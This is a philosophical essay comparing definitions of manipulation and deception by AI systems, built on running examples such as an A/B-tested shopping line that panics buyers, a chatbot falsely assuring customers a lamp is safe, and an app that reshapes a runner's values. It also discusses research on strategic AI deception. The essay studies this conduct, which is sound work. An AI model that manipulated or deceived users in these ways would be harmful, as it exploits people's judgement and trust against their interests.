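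The result was less clear with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. It translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped helping once his knowledge was guaranteed. But the paper suggests that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may instead have revealed what the text was about or made the model put more weight on avoiding harm. It is hard to tell a chatbot that an outcome is guaranteed without changing something else as well.

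### Other definitions of machine intention

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which roughly holds that an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to it. A case with two victims shows why this definition needs refining. Louis plants a bomb under a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if either one were going to survive regardless, because it would kill the other. Neither death therefore counts as intended under the simple test, so the definition has to consider them together.

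Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also show that which results count as intended depends on what we compare the action with. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with another job at the same pay, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her. The same applies to the basket line. Its intended effect is six extra payments compared with an empty space, but only two compared with the line about free returns, if that line would have won four of those six customers.

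Ward and colleagues object to a further step, in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intending a particular result in a way that requires it to be the best one possible. A sleeping user is the best possible result for the video recommender, so the definition implies that the recommender intends him to watch only when he is asleep, the one case it can't affect.

Ashton draws on criminal law to set four conditions for direct intent. The agent must have alternatives, be able to observe or infer the result, be able to foresee that the action could cause it, and aim at it. The aim can be implicit, in which case it is enough that the agent could have done something less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as what courts already do. If a man points a gun he knows is loaded at someone's head and fires, a court can find intent without direct evidence of his thoughts.

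But an implicit aim is easy to have. Bob could have left his garage alone, which would have been safer for Alice's car, so the condition, taken literally, implies that he directly intended to destroy the car. Lawyers usually classify such cases separately as oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. Ashton's second condition matters more for the basket line. The software can observe payments but cannot observe or infer panic, so it can intend only the payments.

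The definition of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, requires less precision about intention. It covers any system that behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to alter someone intentionally and covertly, so nobody has to decide whether the system really intends anything. The basket line probably qualifies. The software gains a point when a customer changes her mind, it behaves as something trying to gain points would, and the screen doesn't show her why she is seeing that line. Ward and colleagues object that the meaning of "as if" here isn't clear, and their own test is one way to clarify it.

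### Two sets of counterfactuals

Except for an explicit aim in Ashton's sense, all these definitions replace a question about a state of mind with one about what would have happened otherwise, which weakens the contrast between intention accounts and dependence accounts. Under simple dependence, we ask what the customer would have done if the app had not shown her the line. Ward and colleagues ask what would have served the app equally well if the customer's response had been settled in advance. Both tests are counterfactual, but simple dependence involves varying the influencer's behaviour to see how the target responds, whereas Ward and colleagues hold the target's response fixed and examine the influencer's behaviour.

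Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model. So if the model is accurate, the target's response did depend on what the agent did. But an agent with a false model can intend an outcome it doesn't cause. For example, a manager who puts up a flashing banner to panic customers into buying passes the test in her own model, even if the banner changes nobody's choice because they were going to buy anyway.

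This kind of intention is also much thinner than what most philosophers of manipulation have in mind. The app can intend a customer to pay and, on the behavioural version, to panic. But it can't intend her to fall short of an ideal that it holds, as Noggle's 1996 account requires, because it has no view about how frightened a lamp buyer should be. The test also doesn't identify manipulation by itself. In the video recommender example, one policy shows people the comedies or dramas they prefer and another shows them addictive clips. Ward and colleagues call the second policy manipulative. But both policies keep people watching, and if people were certain to watch anyway, showing everyone comedies would do just as well. The test therefore finds the same intention behind both. Something else must make the second policy manipulative, such as what the clips do to the viewer.

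Tarsney objects that "as if" intention raises most of the same difficulties as real intention. A system might consistently push people in one direction even though its behaviour as a whole doesn't fit the pursuit of any coherent set of incentives. For example, a chatbot on the lamp company's website might recommend the cheapest lamp to one customer and the most expensive to the next, and contradict itself about bulbs, but still leave most people with an extended warranty they would not want on reflection. Tarsney's definition would count what it says about warranties as manipulative, while the "as if" definition would have trouble doing so because no set of incentives explains its conversations as a whole.

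The objection is right about cases like this, but a defender of intention could accept the result. The chatbot misleads people, and the company should fix it, but it may be no more a manipulator than Brandon was when he happened to message Alice on a bad evening. Tarsney mainly wants to protect people from harmful effects, whatever is "going on inside" the system, and exempting the chatbot would be perverse for that purpose.

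The objection is much weaker for systems with a known target. The shopping software has one objective, which its engineer can read, and she can fix an outcome and rerun the trials, so attributing an intention to it is feasible, though it takes some work. Attributing one to a language model is harder, as GPT-4's translation showed, because it is unclear what the model is pursuing and whether it has understood the situation as the experimenter does. Tarsney expects desires and intentions to be harder to establish in such models than beliefs, on which researchers are making progress.

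Tarsney also concedes in a footnote that, once we settle what an intention is, knowing whether a system has one could help us anticipate risks. A system that intends to deceive, for instance, might do so in a wider range of circumstances. The lamp company's two systems illustrate this. If a regulator bans messages about other people's baskets, the shopping software will go back to its several hundred candidates and may well find another line that makes people panic. But if the company deletes the chatbot's sentence about warranties, the chatbot won't search for a replacement.

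## Testing whether the person's choice depends on the influence

Dependence accounts are based only on what the message did to the customer who read it, not on what the company wanted or what its software was optimizing for.

### Choosing differently without the influence

Simple dependence means that the customer would have chosen differently without the message. This can't define manipulation, because good advice passes the same test, and so do accidents, such as when a stranger's chance resemblance to your ex-partner puts you off an invitation.

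Some cases also suggest that simple dependence isn't necessary for manipulation, because a person can be manipulated even when the influence didn't change her choice. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill counts it as manipulation when a house seller bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes visitors more inclined to make an offer. Suppose that one visitor, Maya, had already decided to make an offer because her mother lives next door. The smell puts her in a happy daze, she forgets about her mother, and she offers the same sum because the place feels like home. Her offer doesn't depend on the cookies, but because of them she acts on a poor reason instead of a good one. Renzo's definition covers people who do the right thing for the wrong reason, so it would count her as manipulated.

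Even if Maya has no complaint because she lost nothing, the same isn't true of Tom, another visitor. The seller bakes cookies and the estate agent also invents a rival bidder. Either would have been enough to make Tom bid, and with neither he would have gone home. Since he would still bid if we took away only the cookies or only the rival, simple dependence implies that neither influence manipulated him.

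We can fix this by removing influences in groups and looking for the smallest group whose removal changes the choice. For Tom, that group is the cookies and the rival together. It excludes the new paint on the front door, which he never noticed, because removing the cookies and the rival is enough to change his choice.

The repair fails when one influence is only a backup. Suppose the agent plans to invent the rival only if the cookies don't work. They work, so he never tells the lie. Tom's bid still doesn't depend on the cookies, since without them he would have heard the lie and bid anyway. Removing both influences would change his choice, but this test would count a lie nobody told as part of what manipulated him. To handle this case correctly, we have to trace which influence actually led him to bid.

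The shopping software behaves much like this agent, since it can replace a deleted line with another alarming one. An experiment that tests whether the person's choice depends on a line therefore has to specify what replaces that line.

### Standards for the way people choose

Honest advice and panic can both change the same choice, so most dependence accounts add a standard to distinguish them. Barnhill uses Noggle's ideals for belief, desire and emotion as her standard, but narrows them. Her version explains why the house seller manipulates people but a baker who puts warm cookies in an open window does not, since a pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a bad reason to buy a house.

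Barnhill narrows the account because people can fall short of an ideal without anyone manipulating them. In two fictional cases, advisers want President George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq. Dick Cheney flatters his image of himself as a tough cowboy, which Barnhill considers manipulation. Karl Rove tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, which Barnhill considers advice. Yet a president who invades a country to win an election is far too self-interested, so he also falls short of an ideal.

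Serving Bush's interests is not enough to clear Rove of manipulation, as another of Barnhill's cases shows. A stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" The medicine is good for him, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulated him into taking it. She therefore ends up defining manipulation as influence that makes someone fall short of the ideals in ways that typically don't serve that person's interests, or probably won't on this occasion. The nurse's case fits this definition because making decisions to please an attractive nurse usually doesn't serve a patient's interests, even though it does here.

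The draft excludes lying and intimidation by listing them as exceptions, and acknowledges that readers may find this ad hoc. It also requires the influence to be intentional and the ideals to be the manipulator's own. The later definition, from 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has neither requirement, so it can apply to a shopping app. Fear of losing a lamp to a stranger typically makes people spend money they would rather have kept, so on the 2014 definition the basket line can manipulate even a customer for whom the lamp is a bargain.

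It is still unclear whose ideals to use. According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether a mental state must be faulty in the influencer's view or faulty in fact. An app has no view of its own, so someone else would have to judge how much fear a lamp warrants.

Allen Wood's account leaves that to the target. On his view, manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about the matter clearly and without error. The heart patient may be glad that he took the pill but dislike that a flirtation determined his choice. Maya may feel the same about her offer. Many people, though, are content to have a smell determine which cookies they choose.

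Barnhill mentions a similar view from Thomas Hill, on which manipulation makes people decide in ways that rational people wouldn't want to. Wood's version relies more on the individual's own judgement, but "without error" still requires somebody to say what counts as an error. Suppose a man picks lottery numbers from his dreams and defends the method. We would have to decide whether his defence contains a mistake before we could say whether an advertisement about lucky dreams disrupts a way of choosing that he would endorse without error.

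### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney judges the choice rather than how the person reached it. Tarsney calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions", and defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of behaviour. The deception definition has the same wording in the 2024 preprint and the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

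A "statement" here is any piece of language, of any length, and it can be true. A politician misleads voters with a true statement by saying that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" when the plan raises everyone's. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either, since people can recognise an advertisement as manipulative and still respond to it. The definition applies to one choice at a time, so a line about baskets could be manipulative for the choice to buy now but harmless for the choice of lamp.

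A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a choice if she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the choice is. Tarsney lists four ways in which these conditions fall short of the ideal ones philosophers often imagine: some relevant information may be unavailable, she may draw the wrong conclusions from the information she has, she may reason badly, and her time is limited. He keeps the conditions this modest so that researchers could put real people in them, or nearly, and find out what they choose.

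Adequate time matters because a speaker can trick people by giving them more information than they have time to assess. In one of Barnhill's cases, a member of Congress overwhelms her listeners with acronyms and unfamiliar programmes. Before they can sort out the facts, she holds up a chart with a red line pointing down and announces that the bill will sink the economy.

By "available" information, Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. This excludes what a company knows privately. Suppose the lamp company's private tests show that the lamp can catch fire, but its chatbot assures customers that it is safe. A customer with all the public records and a week to study them would also believe that the lamp is safe. The assurance therefore doesn't move customers away from what they would endorse, so the definition classes it as neither deceptive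 nor manipulative. To avoid this result, the definition needs to count what the company knows as available too. The same problem arises with the two thousand lamps in the warehouse, unless the company publishes its stock levels.

Tarsney also uses "endorse" in a special sense. A person endorses a choice if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would consider it rational or otherwise appropriate for herself in her actual circumstances. An earlier version of his paper asked what she would do under semi-ideal conditions, but he gave that up because a well-informed person sometimes has different reasons for acting. Suppose a chatbot advises a customer to read the reviews before she buys. Her informed counterpart has already read them and would go straight to the checkout, so if we compared their behaviour, the advice would count as leading the customer away from the standard. But the counterpart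 would still advise someone who hasn't read the reviews to read them. The point comes from metaethics, where "ideal advisor" theories define what a person ought to do as what an idealised version of her would advise.

Tarsney rejects the simpler, objective standard, which counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people to act in ways that really are harmful, because a system that met it might be allowed, or even required, to trick people for their own good. The system might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the quick benefits of exercise to get them to start. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. The subjective standard leaves that decision with the user, whereas under an objective one it would in practice fall to the system's developers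 or regulators, who would be training the system to spread their own views.

### Working out the distance

For beliefs, we can measure "further away" with numbers. Suppose that under semi-ideal conditions a customer would have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.8 that the lamp will still be on sale at the same price next month. Her actual credence is 0.5 until the basket line worries her and lowers it to 0.3. Her distance from 0.8 has grown from 0.3 to 0.5, so the line has misled her.

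Another customer starts at 0.7 and reads "We never run out", which raises his credence to 0.95. The line moved him in the right direction but too far, so his distance from 0.8 has grown from 0.1 to 0.15. It has misled him too, and he might wait a month and find the lamp gone.

For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the two-answer case, with a semi-ideal credence of $q$ and an actual credence of $p$, it is

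$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is zero when $p$ equals $q$. With $q = 0.8$, the two measures compare as follows.

| Change in credence | Plain distance from 0.8 | Divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.193 to 0.534 | Misleads on both |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.026 to 0.140 | Misleads on both |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.193 to 0.140 | Misleads on neither |
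| 0.7 to 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.09 | 0.026 to 0.034 | Misleads on the divergence only |

The measures disagree about the last change because the divergence rises steeply as people get close to certainty, and is infinite at a credence of 1. Whoever applies the definition has to choose a measure, and the result in close cases will depend on that choice.

A customer who goes from 0.5 to 0.95 ends up as overconfident as the one who started at 0.7, but the line has misled only the one who started at 0.7. If half the customers start at each point, the line reduces the average distance from 0.2 to 0.15 while making half of them worse off. Whether it "tends" to mislead then depends on whether we average the distances or count the customers it misleads, and the definition doesn't specify which.

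Distance is harder to define for choices, so Tarsney uses a simple ranking instead. The test compares the option the person would choose if the speaker did nothing with the option she chooses after the statement. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would regard as worse from the semi-ideal vantage point. Suppose a customer would, on reflection, rank a plain lamp first, no lamp second and a designer lamp third, but would buy nothing if left alone. A message is manipulative if it sells her the designer lamp, but not if it sells her the plain one.

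The measure only ranks options, so it does not show how much worse one is than another. Wasting five dollars and losing a house both count as one move down. The measure also compares the result only with what would have happened if the speaker had said nothing. If another customer would prefer a $30 lamp to a $50 lamp, and either lamp to none, a chatbot can hide the $30 lamp from her, sell her the $50 one and still leave her better off than if it had said nothing.

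The basket line changes six choices in every 100. Suppose four of those six customers wish they had kept their money and two are glad they bought the lamp. The line can't make most readers choose worse, because it leaves the other 94 choices unchanged, so "tends" must refer to the six customers whose choices it changes. Among them, the line does more harm than good, at least by headcount.

The silent baseline also handles some cases like Tom's. If the same company uses two alarming lines, each enough on its own to make someone buy, the baseline removes both, so their combined effect counts. If one line comes from the shop and the other from the lamp's manufacturer, the problem returns, because each can point out that the customer would have bought anyway. The definition also doesn't cover Maya, whose choice stayed the same while her reason changed.

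### Good choices reached by tricks

Tarsney's account differs most clearly from the others in the case of the heart patient. If the patient would, on reflection, endorse taking his medicine, then the nurse's flirting moved him towards something he would endorse, so it isn't manipulative on Tarsney's definition.

Tarsney accepts results of this kind. He says that a 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues, which covers influence that bypasses rational deliberation, focuses on process, while he focuses on outcome. He thinks we shouldn't worry if an adviser is so trustworthy that people follow the advice without thinking it over, or if a system uses people's intuitions and rules of thumb to lead them to wise choices.

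These are good examples, but they show only that some shortcuts are harmless. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats damage to the decision process as a harm in its own right, and holds that deception always does a great deal of this damage because it always circumvents rational decision-making. "Always" seems too strong, since someone who believes a lie may reason well from it. But a person can resent a trick that turned out well, and on this view they have something to resent, namely the damage to their decision process.

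Tarsney can meet part of the objection with his other definition, that of deception. If a fitness app exaggerates how quickly exercise will help, and the user would on reflection want to exercise more anyway, the app hasn't manipulated her into exercising, but it has deceived her about the benefits. The definition of deception doesn't cover the nurse, because she told the patient nothing false and he believed nothing false. Neither definition covers emotional influence that leads to a welcome choice, so an app that made lonely people take their pills by flirting with them would not count as manipulative or deceptive.

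### Honest mistakes

An aunt tells her nephew to move his savings to the bank she has used for forty years. She means well, but the bank is in trouble, as its published accounts show. He would not endorse the move under semi-ideal conditions. Her advice would be manipulative if we applied Tarsney's definition to people, but not on Noggle's 1996 account, because she is trying to bring her nephew closer to the truth.

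The definition does excuse some honest mistakes, but not ignorance of facts that could have been discovered. If nobody had known about the bank's troubles, the nephew's well-informed counterpart would also have moved his savings, so the aunt would have led him to a choice he would endorse.

Tarsney's answer about the aunt is that he is setting a standard for AI systems. He argues that it should be stricter than the one we apply to one another, and should cover behaviour that we wouldn't ordinarily call manipulative in a human. People have roughly equal powers of persuasion and long experience of each other's tricks, which limits the damage from mild deception. An AI system can write to millions of people individually, and people may come to trust it without checking. Tarsney admits that he relies on navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular billboards.

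This is a good reason to adopt a strict standard, but it changes what a positive result means. Suppose a chatbot gets a shop's Sunday opening hours wrong. Its answer tends to send people on a pointless trip, so under Tarsney's definitions it is manipulative with respect to going to the shop on Sunday. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes "hallucination", in which a language model confidently invents facts, as a capability problem that should shrink as models improve, and deception and manipulation as alignment problems that will tend to grow. His definitions don't preserve that distinction, because an invented fact and a calculated falsehood can have the same effect on the reader.

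Berger's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* criticises the published definition of deception on similar grounds. Berger argues that definitions based on behaviour alone group simple, less dangerous cases with those that could cause large-scale harm, and give researchers little help in deciding which mechanisms to look for inside a model. Berger proposes a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a system causes a false belief, treats that belief as false, aims for the other party to hold it, and acts as it does for that reason. Berger counts any state that plays the right part in guiding behaviour as a "belief" or "desire", so even a thermostat has some very limited ones.

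Under Berger's definition, the chatbot with the wrong opening hours would not count as strategically deceptive, because it has no correct hours to hide. That is more useful to someone looking for dangerous systems than to the person standing outside a closed shop, whom Tarsney's definition is meant to protect. Berger's definition also requires someone to establish that the belief is false, a judgment Tarsney was trying to leave to the user. The criticism concerns deception, but it also applies to manipulation, since Tarsney defines the two the same way.

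### Informed people who reason badly

Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions think well, so his definition can classify accurate information as deceptive and false information as not. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that a vaccine is safe. If she saw all the evidence and thought about it for a month, her credence would fall to 0.2, because she trusts anecdotes over trials. An accurate leaflet that raises her credence to 0.7 counts as deceptive because it takes her further from 0.2. A false scare story that lowers it to 0.3 takes her closer, so it doesn't count as deceptive.

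Tarsney's general reply is that correcting for bad reasoning requires controversial judgments about what is rational, and that where such judgments aren't controversial, there is generally no need for paternalism. The second claim doesn't help with vaccines, because their safety is much more controversial among the public than among people who study it. The first is stronger. Barnhill's ideals and Wood's "without error" both give the right result about the leaflet, but only by letting someone overrule the woman about the evidence. Many people would happily give that power to an epidemiologist but might hesitate to give it to the company that runs the chatbot.

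The consequences of a wrong result also matter. Tarsney's main remedy for misleading statements in marketing and politics is to have other AI systems add relevant information to them. He doesn't propose banning them. If such a system wrongly flagged the leaflet, the woman would still get it, with some further facts attached, which would do little harm. A regulator who fined companies for every flagged statement would need a better standard.

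A related difficulty can arise even when people reason well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. A patient in semi-ideal conditions would see both figures, but one of them has to come first. If the order affects what he would endorse, the definition gives no single answer about whether his surgeon's phrasing was manipulative. Researchers could test this by presenting the figures in different orders, and where people's considered choices change, the standard doesn't apply.

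### Influence that changes people's values

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared the target of advertising to a man beset by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. The man doesn't misjudge what he wants, and he would still want a chamber pot after learning all the facts about them and thinking for a month.

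Changes of this kind are a problem for any account that relies on the person's own endorsement. Suppose a woman joins a running app in January to get fitter. The app praises her for her place on a leaderboard, and by December she cares about that place for its own sake and runs on an injured knee to keep it. She endorses this when fully informed and unhurried, though it would have appalled her in January. The app's messages therefore count as manipulative if judged by her January values, but not by her December ones.

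Judging the messages one at a time doesn't help. Each may lead her only a little further than she would endorse on the day she reads it, or no further at all, because the earlier messages have already changed her values. But always using the older values would be a mistake. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that makes her better at examining her own life. If we ignored the student's new outlook, we would have to call every teacher, novel or friend that changed what someone cares about manipulative.

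Tarsney's information requirement gives him a partial answer. How the woman came to care about the leaderboard is relevant to whether she should run tomorrow, so under semi-ideal conditions she would see records of how the app's praise had shaped her. She might then decide that her ambition is silly and stop. If she learned this and still wanted to run, that would be some evidence that the ambition is now hers, though a thorough indoctrination would also survive the disclosure.

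The woman probably told the running app in January what she wanted from it, since most such apps ask when people sign up, and someone can show her the app's records in December and ask her again. If her answer is the same but the app is steering her toward something else, the app can't be defended on the grounds that her values changed.

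## Testing whether the influence exists because of its effect

*Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2022) argues that a machine can manipulate people without anyone having intended it to. In one of the paper's cases, Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like that partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. In another case, a streak of mud misleads Jane.

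The stranger has made Daniel want something he would reject on reflection, without engaging his judgement at all. Still, nobody would say that the stranger or the mud manipulated anyone. The stranger's face doesn't look as it does because of its effect on people like Daniel, and the mud isn't there because it misleads people. If we looked only at the effect on Daniel, we would have to call the stranger a manipulator, and perhaps the mud too.

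Pepp and colleagues turn this observation into a condition. Let X be a person, animal, institution or machine that influences someone, Y. Something X does, or some feature of X, manipulates Y only if its occurrence is "partly explained by its tendency to have that influence" on Y or others relevantly like Y (the chapter's wording, quoted by Graff). Including others like Y lets the condition cover software's influence on a customer who opened the app for the first time today.

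The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. A passenger shouts a warning because shouting tends to make drivers brake, so the warning meets the condition, but it isn't manipulation. A further criterion is needed to separate good influence from bad. In the paper's summary for Cardiff University, that criterion is whether the influence bypasses rational decision-making, though Barnhill's or Wood's standard could be used instead.

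The hypothetical Instagram algorithm meets both requirements, despite the engineer's ignorance. Part of the reason it shows people extremist videos is that such videos get them to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. Graff's original version of Alice's evening is similar. Sharely, a fictional social network, shows Alice photos of her friends at parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Its algorithm had learnt that users like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening. The innocent Brandon's message also reached her in that mood, but her mood was not part of his reason for sending it.

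Since X can be an institution, we can also apply the condition to advertising as a whole. Suppose every copywriter in a city believes that popular products are good. On Noggle's 1996 account, none of them manipulates anyone by showing happy crowds around a product. But agencies whose advertisements sell products keep their clients, and new copywriters imitate the advertisements that lasted. After thirty years the city's advertisements are full of crowds, partly because crowds make people buy without thinking about the product. The practice then meets the condition, although no copywriter had a manipulative aim. Joan's presents would meet it too if she kept giving them because they make her relatives feel guilty and visit, and we wouldn't have to assume she has a hidden intention.

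### How an effect can explain its own cause

The basket line could be on the screen because of what it does to customers, even though effects come after their causes. Biologists give the same kind of explanation when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The philosopher Justin Garson uses this example to set out the selected effects theory, on which a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or a similar process, recently selected it for. There are striped zebras now partly because earlier stripes deterred flies, which helped striped zebras leave more offspring than stripeless ones.

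Because functions depend on history, a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say something has gone wrong with it.

In older versions of the theory, only things that reproduce or are copied can have functions. Garson considers this restriction arbitrary. In his broader version, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait to be reproduced, or simply retained, more than its rivals in a population. One of his examples is an infant who learns by trial and error that a piercing cry brings her father more reliably than a quieter one. She cries piercingly from then on, and the cry has the function of bringing him, even though she never worked out why it works. Garson thinks that some social institutions may acquire functions in a similar way, by outlasting others.

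The shopping software resembles the infant. The basket line appears above the payment button because it sold lamps when it was shown before. Its function is to sell lamps, though nobody gave it that function, and it fails to perform it when a customer isn't persuaded.

Besides asking how the line came to be there, we can ask whether the software would drop it if it stopped selling. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* takes this approach when it separates systems that behave manipulatively by accident from those that reliably act on an incentive. It cites a definition of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they differ if the engineer turns off the trials and leaves the winning line in place. The line would then stay even if it stopped selling, yet it would still be there because of its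 effect on earlier customers. Pepp and colleagues' condition concerns why the line occurs, so the historical test seems better. Under the other test, a company could stop manipulating people by turning off the trials, even if it kept using its most manipulative message.

Critics object that Garson's theory assigns too many functions. On a beach, for example, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Bourrat (2021) also objects that the theory seems to assign functions to the wrong things. Garson intends the words "in a population" to exclude such cases.

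A similar problem can arise with shops. Suppose ten lamp shops open on one street, and each owner paints a slogan on the door and never changes it. One owner paints "Everyone round here has one" because his daughter likes the sound of it. The slogan hurries people in, and ten years later only his shop is left. The slogan's effect explains why a shop with that slogan is still trading, but this shop has the slogan because the daughter liked it. If X is the shop, the slogan probably doesn't meet the condition, although it might if X is the street. The basket line is a clearer case because a single system tried the alternatives and kept the winner.

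### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account also relies on function, but adds a lack of concern for reasons as a condition. In his post for Cardiff University, he describes manipulation as influence that aims at a goal by means that weren't chosen to reveal reasons to the target.

His 2021 paper, *(Online) manipulation*, still defined this by what a manipulator has in mind. The manipulator wants to get someone to do something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons she may have for doing it. Roughly, the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it revealed none. The later work no longer requires anyone to think this way. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* allows that animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have goals, understood as functions.

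One of Klenk's examples is the roach motel, a design that makes a subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Its function is to lock customers in. Klenk contrasts this with a remark by Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, that the site's creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk argues that even with such an admission, the link between anyone's intention and the actual influence on a particular user is tenuous, whereas we can identify a function without finding an intention. YouTube's "watch next" recommendations have the function of keeping people watching, and a recommended video can serve that function without giving viewers a reason to watch it.

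To apply Pepp and colleagues' account to the basket line, we would have to show that the line is on the screen partly because it bypasses people's judgement. For Klenk's account, we would only have to show that the line's ability to reveal reasons doesn't explain why it is there. This is much easier to show, since the software scores only payments.

This test may be too easy to meet. The line about free returns gives customers a good reason to buy, but the software would keep it only because it increased sales. On Klenk's definition, it is as manipulative as the basket line, just as the politician with sound arguments is as manipulative as one with bad ones. The 2021 paper accepts a similar result about parents who use whatever gets a small child to do as she is told, and adds that manipulation of this kind is often permissible. Klenk recognises that the account risks counting every generative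 AI system as manipulative, which would make it useless for telling good systems from bad.

He suggests testing for indifference by imagining that the system had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular user, and comparing what it would have produced with what it did produce. In one of his examples, a digital health assistant looks at a user's purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". An assistant that aimed to reveal reasons might have told her how much salt the meal contained. The difference suggests that the actual assistant is indifferent to her reasons.

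The check gives better results than the definition. A shopping app that aimed to reveal reasons might well show the line about free returns, so the check would find no discrepancy and pass the line. But it would also pass the politician, because someone who wanted to inform the voters would have used the same arguments. In practice, the check tests whether the influence reveals reasons, and indifference to revealing them does not affect the result.

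The company could also make the software less indifferent by having the engineer admit to the trials only lines that give accurate information relevant to whether to buy. The winning line would then be on the screen partly because it reveals reasons and partly because it sells. Klenk writes that revealing reasons should play "a decisive role" in the choice of influence. It plausibly does here, since no line can reach a customer without passing this filter.

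### Being manipulated as suffering an injustice

Klenk also has an account of what it is to be manipulated, which is separate from Klenk's indifference account. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. An injustice here is any violation of a right or entitlement, even a trivial one.

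In *Othello*, Iago wrongs Othello by disregarding his reasons, and that wrong explains why Othello believes his wife is unfaithful. If a bad dream had given Othello the same belief, his story would be tragic, but he wouldn't have been manipulated. Even if his wife really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how he came to believe it.

An injustice in a person's history can cause an attitude without making that attitude manipulated. Klenk borrows an example from David Enoch in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She plays to pass the time and comes to love it. The kidnapping caused her passion, but Klenk argues that the passion isn't manipulated because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice.

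On this account we have to explain the customer's purchase rather than the line on her screen, which is what Pepp and colleagues' account has us explain, and the answers can differ. Klenk discusses underpasses built so low that certain groups couldn't get to the beach. If every citizen is entitled to use the beach, an injustice explains why those people stay away, and Klenk concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them. This seems wrong. The underpasses don't change what those people want or believe, so "excluded" is a better description than "manipulated".

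The exception for the piano player is also hard to limit. Suppose a council neglects its duty to repair a road sign, and a driver follows the sign into a field. Klenk could deny that the driver was manipulated, since she would have made the same mistake if the wind had turned the sign. But Othello would also have made the same mistake if he had come across misleading evidence by chance. Klenk leaves a full account of the relevant kind of explanation for later, and without one the test is hard to apply to new cases.

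### Selection for clicks, with panic as a by-product

The software selects lines that bring in payments, and the Instagram algorithm selects videos that keep people watching. Neither measures whether anyone's judgement was bypassed. The bypassing may be only a by-product. If so, it doesn't explain why the line or the video is there, and neither system meets Pepp and colleagues' condition.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a property from selection *of* things that happen to have it. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. There has been selection *for* pumping blood, because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. This led to selection *of* things that thump, but only because the thumping came along with the pumping. *From Toys to Games* describes a toy that Sober uses to make the same point. It contains balls of different sizes and colours, and a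 series of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the base. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom after some shaking. The green balls were selected for being small, and would still have reached the bottom if they had been painted red.

If panic makes people pay, the software selected the line for causing panic, just as the toy selects balls for their size. If panic only accompanies whatever makes people pay, it is like the balls' colour. The software doesn't need to record panic for it to be selected for, since the toy doesn't measure the balls either. This test therefore differs from Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention, on which a system can intend only what appears in its own model of the world. If the line sells by causing panic, the software selected it both for causing panic and for sales, just as hearts were selected both for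 contracting and for pumping. It therefore doesn't help the company to say that the software selected the line for sales.

We can see how much the panic adds to sales by imagining the line without it. Out of every 100 customers, 60 buy when the space is empty, 66 when it shows the basket line and, let's suppose, 64 when it shows the free-returns line. In the table, the basket line's six extra payments come partly from panic and partly from customers who sensibly treat popularity as a sign of quality.

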